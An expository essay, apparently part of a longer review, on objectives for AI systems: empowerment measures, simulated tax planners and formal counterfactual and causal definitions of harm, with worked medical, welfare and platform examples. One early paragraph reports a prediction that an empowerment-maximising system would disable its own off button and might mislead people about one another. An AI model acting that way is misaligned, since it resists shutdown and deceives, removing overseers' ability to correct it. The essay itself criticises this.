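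*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives similar formulas from axioms and gives a general condition. If 1/X^ξ replaces 1/X, gains for k other people who start with two options each cannot outweigh the loss as long as k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Keeping gains for a million others from outweighing Cleo's loss would require a ξ of about 20. At that value, the objective depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

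In small models, the system can compute all this exactly by working backwards from the final states. In larger ones, it first learns how people would pursue each goal and then learns its own policy. The 2025 paper tested this in a grid world with one robot and one human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it did not know where the human wanted to go. Because the test included only one human, it could not show how the system would trade one person's power against another's. The 2026 paper adds no experiments.

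Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. The system would probably disable a button that destroys it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the system's help. It might also mislead people about one another if accurate beliefs would leave them able to achieve less. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when measured human power goes up. Disabling the button seems a clear problem, though, because the system would rely on its own estimate of its usefulness, and people are most likely to want the button when that estimate is wrong.

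Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested a case with two people, using a simpler measure of power based on how much a person's actions reveal about what happens next. They generated 400 small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, assistants trained to increase the user's power left the bystander with less power than a randomly acting assistant did. For assistants that inferred the user's goal and pursued it, the range was 49% to 96%, with the highest rate when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place.

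Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's power. In 106 layouts where the user's assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's power in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and Yang and colleagues know of no correct way to weight the two people.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a measure of power based only on influence can favour control over things nobody cares about. Such a measure could rank a lamp with a thousand colours above a heater with three settings, even for a tenant who only wants to be warm. Counting the goals a person can reach avoids this, but someone has to decide which goals to count. In simulations of random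 environments, the influence-based and goal-based measures ranked the same state highest only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

### Taxing a simulated economy

An AI system can also optimise a social objective inside a simulation, which serves as its causal model. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. Each agent's utility rises with its coins and falls with its labour. An AI planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents.

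Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. One was a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with each agent's weight inversely proportional to its coins. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If the bus scores were incomes, this product would be 12 for Express, 14 for Mixed and 16 for Local.

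The planner and the agents all learn by reinforcement learning. Training them together is unstable because every change in taxes changes what the agents should do. The agents therefore trained for 50 million steps without taxes and then for a billion with them. The early tax rates were mostly random, so that the agents learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

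In a simple economy where everyone decides once, the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal in that economy. In the four-agent trading economy, the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The ranking of the other tax systems depended on the objective. The Saez tax always produced higher weighted utility than a simplified version of United States federal taxes, but often scored lower on equality times productivity.

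The simulation also showed effects that the Saez formula leaves out. In an example of interference, a higher rate in the second-highest bracket led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, even though they never earned enough to pay that rate. High earners also learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets.

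The agents learned these responses, but the programmers had decided what the agents could do and want. Simulated taxpayers cannot emigrate, hide income or vote out the planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the welfare ranking holds only for the chosen welfare function and only if people have no responses outside the modelled actions. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), repeats the warning.

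### Language models as citizens

More recent simulations use language models as agents, in the hope that they have learned from human writing how people behave. *LLM Economist* (2025) has a small Llama model play 100 workers, with skills drawn from a distribution fitted to a US census survey. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model sets the taxes, and its policy had the best social outcome of the four tax systems tested, including Saez's. *AgentEconomist* (2026) adds firms, a bank and two markets, so that researchers can try policies with little precedent, such as a universal basic income.

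The welfare gains in such studies are for simulated people. Drawing workers' skills from a survey makes the starting point realistic, but it does not test whether the simulated workers respond to a tax as real people would. Some projects also compare their results with real data. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers whose overall behaviour the researchers checked against census and labour statistics. The paper treats simulation as a complement to existing methods, useful for generating and stress-testing hypotheses.

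*Economic World Model* (2026) uses a stricter check. It bases household behaviour on a survey of American consumer spending. One experiment fits the wider economy to data from 2015–2019, then compares the model's forecasts with what happened in 2020–2025. Accurate forecasts would be evidence for the model, but only under the policies that governments adopted, because two simulations could match the same history and still predict different effects from a tax that nobody has tried.

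Language models can also write the world model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine simple games into formal models. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own versions. The average structural agreement was 0.37 out of 1, and the main error was extra structure. Some mismatches may be harmless differences in detail, and the language models ran with their reasoning switched off, so current systems may do better. Still, extra structure is a particular problem for an objective that counts reachable goals, because an action that exists only in the world model can be mistaken for an option a person has.

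Optimisation makes such errors worse. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good tax schedules in a simulation whose errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the winning schedule will look about 3.2 points better than it is, because the planner picks the schedule with the most favourable error. Soft maximisation reduces this effect, but it sometimes passes over a policy that really is better.

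### Losses inside an average

Even a perfect simulation would not help with losses that the objective ignores. Suppose a new timetable swaps Ana's and Cleo's scores under Express. The total, the product and the lowest score all stay the same, but Ana's score drops from 10 to 1. If the city thinks she has a legitimate complaint, its objective has to include a comparison with the old timetable. An interventional model can provide that comparison, because it predicts Ana's expected score under each timetable.

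This is harder when the model predicts only group averages, as in Viviano and Bradic's method. Policies with the same average gain can make very different numbers of people worse off, as with the two groups of arrestees who had the same success rates. An objective that accounts for these losses has to be counterfactual, unless a recorded characteristic such as age separates the people who gain from those who lose.

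## Harm as a comparison with a default action

The most widely held philosophical definition of harm is also counterfactual. In its standard form, given in Carlson's *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (2018), an action harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. This explains how a painless death can be a harm. In an example from Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, a doctor slows a patient's decline. The patient is worse off than before the treatment but better off than they would have been without it, so the definition correctly implies that the doctor has helped.

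Two kinds of case are problems for the definition. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few people would say that she harmed him. And if someone breaks your nose with a punch when you would otherwise have been hit with a baseball bat, the punch is a benefit under the definition. Philosophers call this second difficulty the preemption problem. According to Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, it has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the definition or even the notion of harm.

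Carlson also describes a darts game in which hitting board 1 wins $1,000, hitting a thin ring around it wins $1,200, and hitting board 2 wins $100. Suppose a player who hits board 1 would otherwise have hit the ring, while a player who hits board 2 would otherwise have missed everything. By the definition, winning $1,000 is a harm and winning $100 is a benefit, yet nobody has a reason to aim at board 2. The problem arises because the definition compares each throw with a different alternative. A designer can avoid it by comparing every option with the same default action.

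### Harm, benefit and a penalty

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *First do no harm*, turned this idea into an objective for AI systems. Their setting is a structural causal model in which an agent takes an action a in a context x, an outcome y follows, and U is the utility of the person affected. If ā is the default action, the harm done is

h(a, x, y) = E[max{0, U(ā, x, Y(ā)) − U(a, x, y)} | a, x, y].

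Here Y(ā) is the person's potential outcome under the default, and the average runs over the background factors that fit what happened. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Taking the maximum with zero keeps one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. The agent then maximises the expected value of the harm-penalised utility

V = U − λh,

where λ is its harm aversion. At λ = 0 this is ordinary expected utility. At λ = 1 the agent accepts one unit of extra harm only in return for at least two units of extra benefit, and in general it wants 1 + λ.

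Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures everyone except the 20% who have a fatal allergy to it, and the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered anyway. Out of 100 patients, the response types are:

| Survives | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
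| Only with treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Only without treatment | 0 | 10 |
| In neither case | 20 | 10 |

Eighty patients survive with either treatment. If the default is no treatment and the utility is survival, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The penalised scores are 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ. The formula also applies once the outcome is known. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without it, whereas a patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway.

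Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. They cite no study of doctors' choices, but the preference is easy to understand when the survival rates are equal. The choice is harder when they differ. If only 10% of patients had the allergy, 90 out of 100 patients would survive with treatment 2, but it would kill five who would otherwise have lived. An agent with λ below 2 would choose it. An agent with λ = 3 would choose treatment 1 and let ten more people die to avoid causing those five deaths. The causal model does not determine whether that choice is right.

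### An investment and a drug dose

A standard way to make a system cautious is to penalise variance. Richens and colleagues use an investment assistant to show how this differs from penalising harm. Alice has an investment whose return is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation both equal to $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her a guaranteed $80. The default action is to leave the investment unchanged.

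An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies Alice's stake by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance reduces the bet as the penalty grows, from 20 times the original stake to 1.6 times, and then cancels the investment. It never adds the guaranteed $10, however strong the penalty, because doing so would leave the market's ups and downs in place. The assistant penalises all of this variation as if its own action had caused it, although Alice had already accepted it.

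The harm-averse assistant never cancels, because Alice would often have earned more than $80. Cancelling therefore has an expected harm of about $51, while adding $10 has none. But the assistant adds the $10 only if λ is above about 11.9, which means counting harm almost 13 times as heavily as benefit. At lower values of λ, it bets 20 times the stake, because the average gain of $1,900 outweighs an expected harm of about $158. Harm aversion is a poor substitute for caution about risk, and Alice would probably want some of both.

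In a second illustration, Richens and colleagues choose a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They take the relation between dose and response from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combines five clinical trials. The dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 mg, which improves patients' scores on a symptom scale by 10.4 points more than a placebo. With a dose of zero as the default, setting λ = 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. They also find that a still lower dose has 2% less effect and 90% less expected harm.

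The safer dose looks much better in percentages than in absolute amounts. By the paper's formula, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points. Lowering the dose to about 16.3 mg to avoid this harm reduces the average improvement by 0.2 points, roughly 45 times the harm avoided.

The estimate of harm is also doubtful. Richens and colleagues represent the variation in patients' responses with two variances, 0.03 and 0.10, but in Crippa and Orsini's analysis these describe uncertainty about the average curve. Individual patients varied far more, with standard deviations of 18 to 29 points within the trial groups. The model assumes that most of this variation would be the same for each patient with or without the drug, so it cancels out. If a patient's outcomes with and without the drug were instead independent, each with a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected harm would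 be about 9.5 points. No one can tell from the trials which assumption is closer to the truth.

"Harm" in this example means less improvement in symptoms, so it leaves out the side effects that usually give doctors a reason to lower a dose. A later analysis of 12 studies, *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, found that the drug's benefit levels off at 8 to 12 mg, well below both doses. The example is useful for showing how to do the calculation, but not for choosing a dose.

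### What the theorems prove

Richens and colleagues prove four main theorems. The first is that an action's expected utility, minus the default's, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. For both treatments, the difference in expected utility is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which equals 0.3 − 0 for one and 0.4 − 0.1 for the other. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

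The other three theorems concern actions the paper calls strictly harmful, meaning that some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is an example, since treatment 1 saves as many people and harms no one. An objective is strictly harmful if maximising it can lead to such an action.

By the second theorem, harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, for any causal model, utility function, default action and positive λ. This is because an alternative with at least as much utility and less harm would have a higher score, so the agent would have chosen it.

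The third and fourth theorems are about changes in the environment. They assume that outcomes matter enough to the person affected that, for any two of the actions considered, the best result of either is better than the worst result of the other. This rules out, for instance, a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated. The third theorem shows that, under this assumption, some change in how outcomes come about makes expected utility a strictly harmful objective. The fourth extends this to every objective that averages a factual score, including a reward learned from human feedback, if the assumption holds for the default action and at least two others.

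A small example illustrates the proof. Suppose 50 of 100 patients survive without treatment, 50 with drug A and 50 with drug B. Drug B kills 25 people who would have lived untreated and saves 25 who would have died. Drug A kills 40 and saves 40 in one possible world, and kills 10 and saves 10 in another. The survival rates are the same in both worlds, so a factual objective gives each drug the same score in both. If A scores higher, the agent chooses the more harmful drug in the first world, and if B scores higher, it does so in the second. If the scores are equal, the agent could choose the more harmful drug in either world.

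Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with factual objectives may look safe in training and are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes, even if developers retrain them. That is correct by their definitions, but the theorems prove only that a damaging change exists and don't estimate how likely it is. The two worlds also produce identical outcome data, so the harm-averse agent does better only if someone has already given it the right causal model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse agent with a wrong model can still do damage. An outsider might at least find out something about what such an agent believes, because *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses an AI system's observed behaviour to derive limits on how much harm the system expects a decision to do.

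For expected utility, the third theorem is about exact ties, because the agent has already chosen an action with the highest expected utility and an alternative that is at least as good can only be equally good. Such ties are rare in practice. Near-ties are more common, but in a near-tie the less harmful action has slightly lower expected utility, and whether the reduction in harm justifies that loss depends on λ.

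The fourth theorem's claim about "any factual objective" is slightly too strong. An objective that gives one point for taking the default action and none for any other action is factual but never strictly harmful, because the default does no harm compared with itself. The proof excludes this case by making the agent choose between options that do not include simply taking the default. The exception has little practical importance, because nobody would build an AI system that always takes the default.

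More fundamentally, the theorems count against an objective only for people who accept their definition of harm. Someone who thinks that only the number of survivors matters will consider treatments 1 and 2 equally good and won't object to an agent that picks either. Others accept that harm matters but define it differently, for instance by asking whether the action actually caused a bad outcome. The theorems show that an objective that ignores a certain comparison will sometimes favor actions that do worse on it, but the reason to care about that comparison has to come from examples like the two treatments.

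### The default can reverse the verdict

Even in that example, the conclusion depends on the default. Suppose treatment 2 is already standard practice and the doctor measures harm against it. Of every 100 patients, 16 would survive treatment 2 but die under treatment 1, because they have no allergy and treatment 1 does not work for them. Treatment 1 now has an expected harm of 0.16, and treatment 2 has none because it is the default. Both still save 80 patients, so a doctor with any harm aversion should now prefer treatment 2, even though some patients are fatally allergic to it.

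Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default. They leave the choice to whoever asks the question, and their examples show what it can depend on. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor withholds all treatment, the natural default is treatment 1, and the doctor's inaction harms 30 patients in 100. If a passer-by with no duty of care fails to treat the patient, the default is no treatment, so there is no harm. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop clerk harms him by refusing to hand over clubs he has paid for. When a doctor follows guidelines by giving treatment 2 and the patient dies of the allergy, Richens and colleagues compare treatment 2 with no treatment, because the question seems to be about the drug's effect rather than the doctor's conduct.

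They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and point out that medical researchers also have to say what they are comparing a drug with. This is a good answer when the aim is to describe what happened, since a researcher can report results against two comparisons. An AI system that maximises harm-penalised utility, however, needs a single default before it can act. Some philosophers go further in defending the need for a comparison. Alastair Norcross holds that claims about harm make sense only relative to a stated alternative. Eggleston rejects this view in *Some Acts Really Harm* and defends the ordinary claim that an act simply harms someone.

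The designer also cannot avoid the problem of choosing a default by using each option as the default for the others, because these pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments, in which the first is less harmful than the second, the second less harmful than the third, and the third less harmful than the first.

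Immerman looks for a neutral default, one that neither helps nor harms. He considers a man who chokes a victim and would have dismembered the victim if he had not been practising anger management. The choking is a benefit compared with what the attacker would otherwise have done, but Immerman compares it with doing nothing to the victim, so it counts as a harm.

Third parties complicate this further. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2 from him. Richens and colleagues want to count Alice's theft as a harm, so they hold Eve's behaviour fixed and leave out the effect Alice has through Eve. Now suppose Alice shoots and kills a prisoner to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The causal model is the same except for its labels, but here they include the effect through Eve and conclude that Alice did no harm overall. In both cases the default is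 for Alice not to act. The designer therefore has to specify both the default and which effects count, and the equations cannot determine either.

### Three defaults for a benefits office

In social systems, several default actions are usually reasonable. Suppose that 100 people apply to a benefits office for help with their rent, and that the law entitles 60 of them to it. Caseworkers pay 45 of the 60, along with five people who do not qualify. The office is considering an AI system that would pay 52 of the 60 and nobody else. The system would pay 12 entitled people whom the caseworkers would refuse, but it would refuse five entitled people whom the caseworkers would pay.

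Let a claimant's utility be 1 with the money and 0 without it. Each score in the table is the harm-penalised utility with λ = 1, which equals the number of people paid minus the number left worse off than under the default.

| Default | Worse off under the AI system | Better off under the AI system | AI system's score | Caseworkers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody decides the claims | 0 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
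| The caseworkers decide | 10 | 12 | 42 | 50 |
| The office applies the law correctly | 8 | 0 | 44 | 35 |

The AI system harms no one if the default action is to do nothing. If the default is standard practice, the system harms ten people, and the office should keep its caseworkers. If the default is set by the law, the system harms eight people and benefits none, but it is still the better choice because the caseworkers harm fifteen.

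Doing nothing is a poor default for a benefits office, although it is the usual default in engineering and a sensible one for many machines. If nobody decides the claims, nobody gets any money, so compared with that default, a system that refused 99 claimants out of 100 would harm none of them. An entitled claimant is in much the same position as Bob after he has paid for his golf clubs, so the office can't defend a refusal by pointing out that it could have ignored the claim.

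Using the caseworkers' decisions as the default protects people who would lose money because of the change. This protection has some moral weight, especially if they relied on past payments when signing a lease. But it also preserves the caseworkers' mistakes. Five of the ten people whom the system harms were never entitled to the money. Three other people are entitled to it, but both the caseworkers and the system refuse them, so they are not counted as harmed.

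The legal default is the closest to what a claimant could complain about in court. It resembles a proposal that Immerman discusses and rejects, which compares an action with the moral minimum, where the agent fulfils its obligations and does nothing more. Its weakness is that someone has to know what the law requires in each case. If the system knew that, the office could tell it to apply the law and would not need a harm penalty. The legal default is more useful for checking a system afterwards, when an appeals panel can decide which of a sample of refusals were wrong. Even the panel's members may disagree where the law is vague, for example about what counts as a reasonable rent.

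For an office like this, I would rank the law first for measuring harm and add separate, temporary protection for people who relied on the old decisions.

### Inaction from the start or from now

"Doing nothing" also has to start at a particular time. AI safety researchers face this problem when they try to penalise an agent's side effects, which are changes to its surroundings that its task did not require. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing agents' actions roughly as an insurer would. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if, compared with a null action, it changes the probabilities of what happens next outside the agent, and the agent cannot easily and cheaply reverse the change by itself.

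For a single action, the null action is fairly clear. For a system that has been running for a year, it could mean that the system never started, or that it stops now. Suppose the benefits office installs the AI system and the caseworkers find other jobs. If the system had never started, the caseworkers would still be deciding claims. This is the comparison in the second row of the table, with ten people worse off. If the system stops now, nobody decides the claims. This is the comparison in the first row, with no one worse off. The system makes the same decisions in both cases, and appears harmless by the second standard only because the office has come to depend on it.

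If the default is inaction from now on, the comparison also leaves out the continuing effects of the system's earlier mistakes. Suppose the system wrongly stops a family's rent payments in March. In April, the comparison starts from a world where the payments have already stopped, so leaving them stopped counts as no further harm. If the default is inaction from the start, the family would still be receiving the money in the comparison world, so the harm continues to count until the system restores the payments.

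Comparing with inaction from the start has a different defect if the penalty covers every change and not just losses. Suppose the system's payments save a family from eviction. In the comparison world the family loses its home, so the system could reduce its penalty by letting the eviction happen. With inaction from now, the rescued family is already part of the starting point, so undoing the rescue would not reduce the penalty. The harm penalty avoids the problem because it counts only losses, which it can identify because the designer has specified what is good for people. Side-effect penalties are often meant to protect things that the designer forgot to mention, and in that case the system cannot tell whether a change is good or bad.

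Recent work on harm-averse learning makes its comparisons one step at a time. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an agent the reward

R = Y − β × (harm rate),

where Y is the outcome at the current step, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the harm rate is the proportion of people in the same state who do worse at that step than they would under a reference action. The designer either fixes the reference action in advance or takes it from a baseline policy. In their example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

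This comparison is much easier to compute than an entire alternative history, but it can miss harm that arrives late. If a decision in May leads to an eviction in August, the claimant may be no worse off in May than under the reference action. The eviction still lowers the expected total, so the agent takes it into account, but the agent never incurs the extra penalty for harm. The harm rate also treats losing one dollar the same as losing a home. Li and colleagues define a second measure that accounts for the size of the loss. To capture delayed harm, a designer could run the model forward from both actions and compare the results months later, but this would rely on longer predictions.

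The office should choose its default before seeing the results. A company selling the AI system would prefer the first row of the table, and the caseworkers' union would prefer the second. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime* requires a contract to fix the safe default in advance, so that an operator cannot pick whichever one makes its agent look best. The parties can still agree on a bad default.

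A default that refers to the caseworkers' decisions also becomes harder to apply over time, because eventually nobody knows what they would have decided. The office could keep a few caseworkers on to judge a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers. Because a caseworker can judge a claim without acting on it, the office would have both decisions for each claimant in the sample and could count how many the system refused but a caseworker would have paid. The two decisions would not show whether a claimant who lost their home would have kept it with the money.

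## Harm as being caused to end up badly off

A military drone sent to protect refugees bombs their camp and kills them because it misidentifies the camp as a rebel one. Rebels were about to kill everyone there, so the refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, and a comparison with doing nothing finds no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that the drone clearly did harm them. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it actually caused an outcome below a default level of utility and an alternative could have led to a better outcome. Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default level of utility.

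### What counts as a cause

Under the usual legal test for causation, a defendant's act caused the damage if the damage would not have happened "but for" that act. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, yet most people say that she broke the bottle.

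Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, keeps the but-for test but lets the analyst hold some variables at the values they actually had. The model needs separate variables for each throw and each hit, and Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not already done so. The test then goes as follows:

1. Remove Suzy's throw and let the equations run. Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters, so the plain but-for test fails.
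2. Remove Suzy's throw again, but hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, which is no. The bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause.
3. Remove Billy's throw. The bottle still shatters, because Suzy's rock hits it. The analyst cannot hold "Suzy's rock hits" at no, because it did hit. Billy's throw is not a cause.

In step 2, an accurate throw misses for no reason, which the equations would never produce. Halpern justifies this step on the grounds that people defend the same verdict by pointing out that Billy's rock did not in fact hit anything.

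Beckers and colleagues state the test as a contrast. X = x rather than X = x′ causes outcome O = o rather than O = o′ if:

- **AC1:** X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, such that the outcome would have been o′ instead of o if X had been x′ while W kept its actual values.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X would pass the test.

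X can combine several variables, such as the decisions of three companies. With u for the person's utility and d for the default utility, X = x harms the person if:

- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** For some x′ and o′, X = x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The harm is strict if, in addition:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have produced with nothing held fixed.

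In the drone's case, the analyst holds fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees. Under that assumption, the refugees would have lived without the bombing. If the default is being alive, the drone harmed them.

### The two accounts on hard cases

Alice's decision to keep her golf clubs causes Bob to go without them, so H2 holds. But if Bob's default is to have no clubs, H1 fails and Alice does not harm him. Beckers and colleagues would set a higher default for a caddy whose employer had bought him clubs every season. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

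In another example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its makers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob, because he would have been unhurt if it had not steered and the variable "hits the stationary car" had been held at its actual value, no. H3 fails, because without holding that variable fixed, Bob would have been worse off if the car had done nothing. Bob argues that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and if he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The manufacturer can therefore get a more favourable verdict by leaving options out of the model.

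Suppose three social media platforms show their users the same false rumour that a local bank is about to fail. Any one of them would have been enough to start a run on the bank. The bank closes, and Dana loses her savings. If a platform harms Dana only when she ends up worse off than she would have been had it not shown the rumour, then no single platform harmed her, because the other two would have started the run anyway.

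By the clauses above, no single platform harmed Dana either. If one platform withholds the rumour, the others still start the run, even when their decisions are held at their actual values. But the three decisions together satisfy AC2, and they satisfy AC3 because no smaller group could have prevented the run. The platforms therefore harmed Dana jointly, and each decision is "part of a cause". *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) notes Halpern's suggestion that "part of a cause" is what people ordinarily mean by a cause, and on that reading each platform harmed her.

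The result changes if one platform's users emptied the bank before anyone else reacted. That platform is then in Suzy's position and harmed Dana by itself, while the other two are in Billy's.

| Case | Compared with a default action | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drone kills refugees whom rebels would have killed | No harm, unless the analyst holds the rebels' behaviour fixed | Harm |
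| Alice keeps her golf clubs | No harm if keeping them is the default | No harm if Bob's default is to have none |
| Car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | No harm if doing nothing is the default | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Three platforms start a bank run together | No harm by any one platform | Joint harm, with each platform part of the cause |
| One platform starts the run before the others can | No harm, unless the analyst holds the others' effects fixed | Harm by that platform |

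A comparison with a default action can also reveal the joint harm if the analyst treats the three decisions as one action and compares it with the case where no platform shows the rumour. However, the analyst has to choose that group of decisions in advance, whereas AC2 and AC3 identify it.

### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the amount of harm as

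max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

using the alternative and outcome that make it largest among those for which the action is a cause. Suppose a waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the default on a $100 bill is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, while maximising the waiter's utility would take all $30. A system that minimises harm in this sense can finish its task.

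For the two treatments discussed earlier, the formula gives different results from a comparison with no treatment. Here the default is being cured.

| Out of 100 patients | Deaths | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| Treatment 1 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

All 20 deaths under treatment 2 count as harm, because the drug killed those patients before the disease could. Of the 20 patients who die under treatment 1, 16 would have survived treatment 2. The figure of 46 follows from the same assumptions, under which many of the untreated patients who die would have survived at least one of the treatments. Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody.

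When outcomes are uncertain, one approach multiplies the harm in each possible situation by a weight w(p), instead of its probability p, and adds up the results. For example, suppose a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A safe trip has utility 1 at the limit and 0.9 at the lower speed, and death has utility −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet most people prefer cars that drive at the limit. Setting the weight of the tiny probabilities to zero reproduces this preference.

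This describes reasonably well how people react to familiar risks, but it is a poor rule for a manufacturer. Over a billion trips, the lower speed would prevent about 500 fatal crashes. People also make the opposite mistake. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to decide how far the weights should follow people's actual reactions.

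One way to combine harm across people is to add up each person's harm, then add a fixed penalty α if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, an average of 0.01. If all the victims live in one neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average there is 0.5. With β = 0.1, the penalty applies to this policy but not to one that spreads the same total harm evenly. Someone has to list the groups in advance. If every available policy disproportionately harms some listed group, the penalty applies to all of them, so only the sum of harms affects which policy is chosen.

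They also apply the theory to a hospital that could kill a healthy visitor, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. They argue that if everyone's default is their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This argument works only if the patients' current state includes the death they are facing. If their default is to stay alive, letting them die satisfies H1 and H2, and the hospital harms all five.

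### Objections from the other side

Richens and colleagues argue that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. Had the officer tried to rescue him, this sharpshooter would have held fire, but another would have killed the soldier instead. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that the other sharpshooter did not fire. With that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though a real attempt would have failed.

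This is a serious problem, because the same step produced the right answer for Suzy and the drone. One possible fix is to ignore situations that are too abnormal. That might clear the officer, since it is abnormal for a sharpshooter to spare an easy target. But it is also abnormal for an accurate throw to miss, and if we ignore that situation, Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

Other objections concern the default utility. Suppose Eve robs Bob, and would not have dared to if Alice had given him a golf club to carry. For the robbery to count as harm, Bob's default has to be higher than his utility after being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming him by keeping her clubs, even though she had no duty to give him anything. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to depend on context, so they could use a lower one when asking about Alice. That would give them much the same freedom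 they criticise in Richens and colleagues, who choose case by case which causal paths to count.

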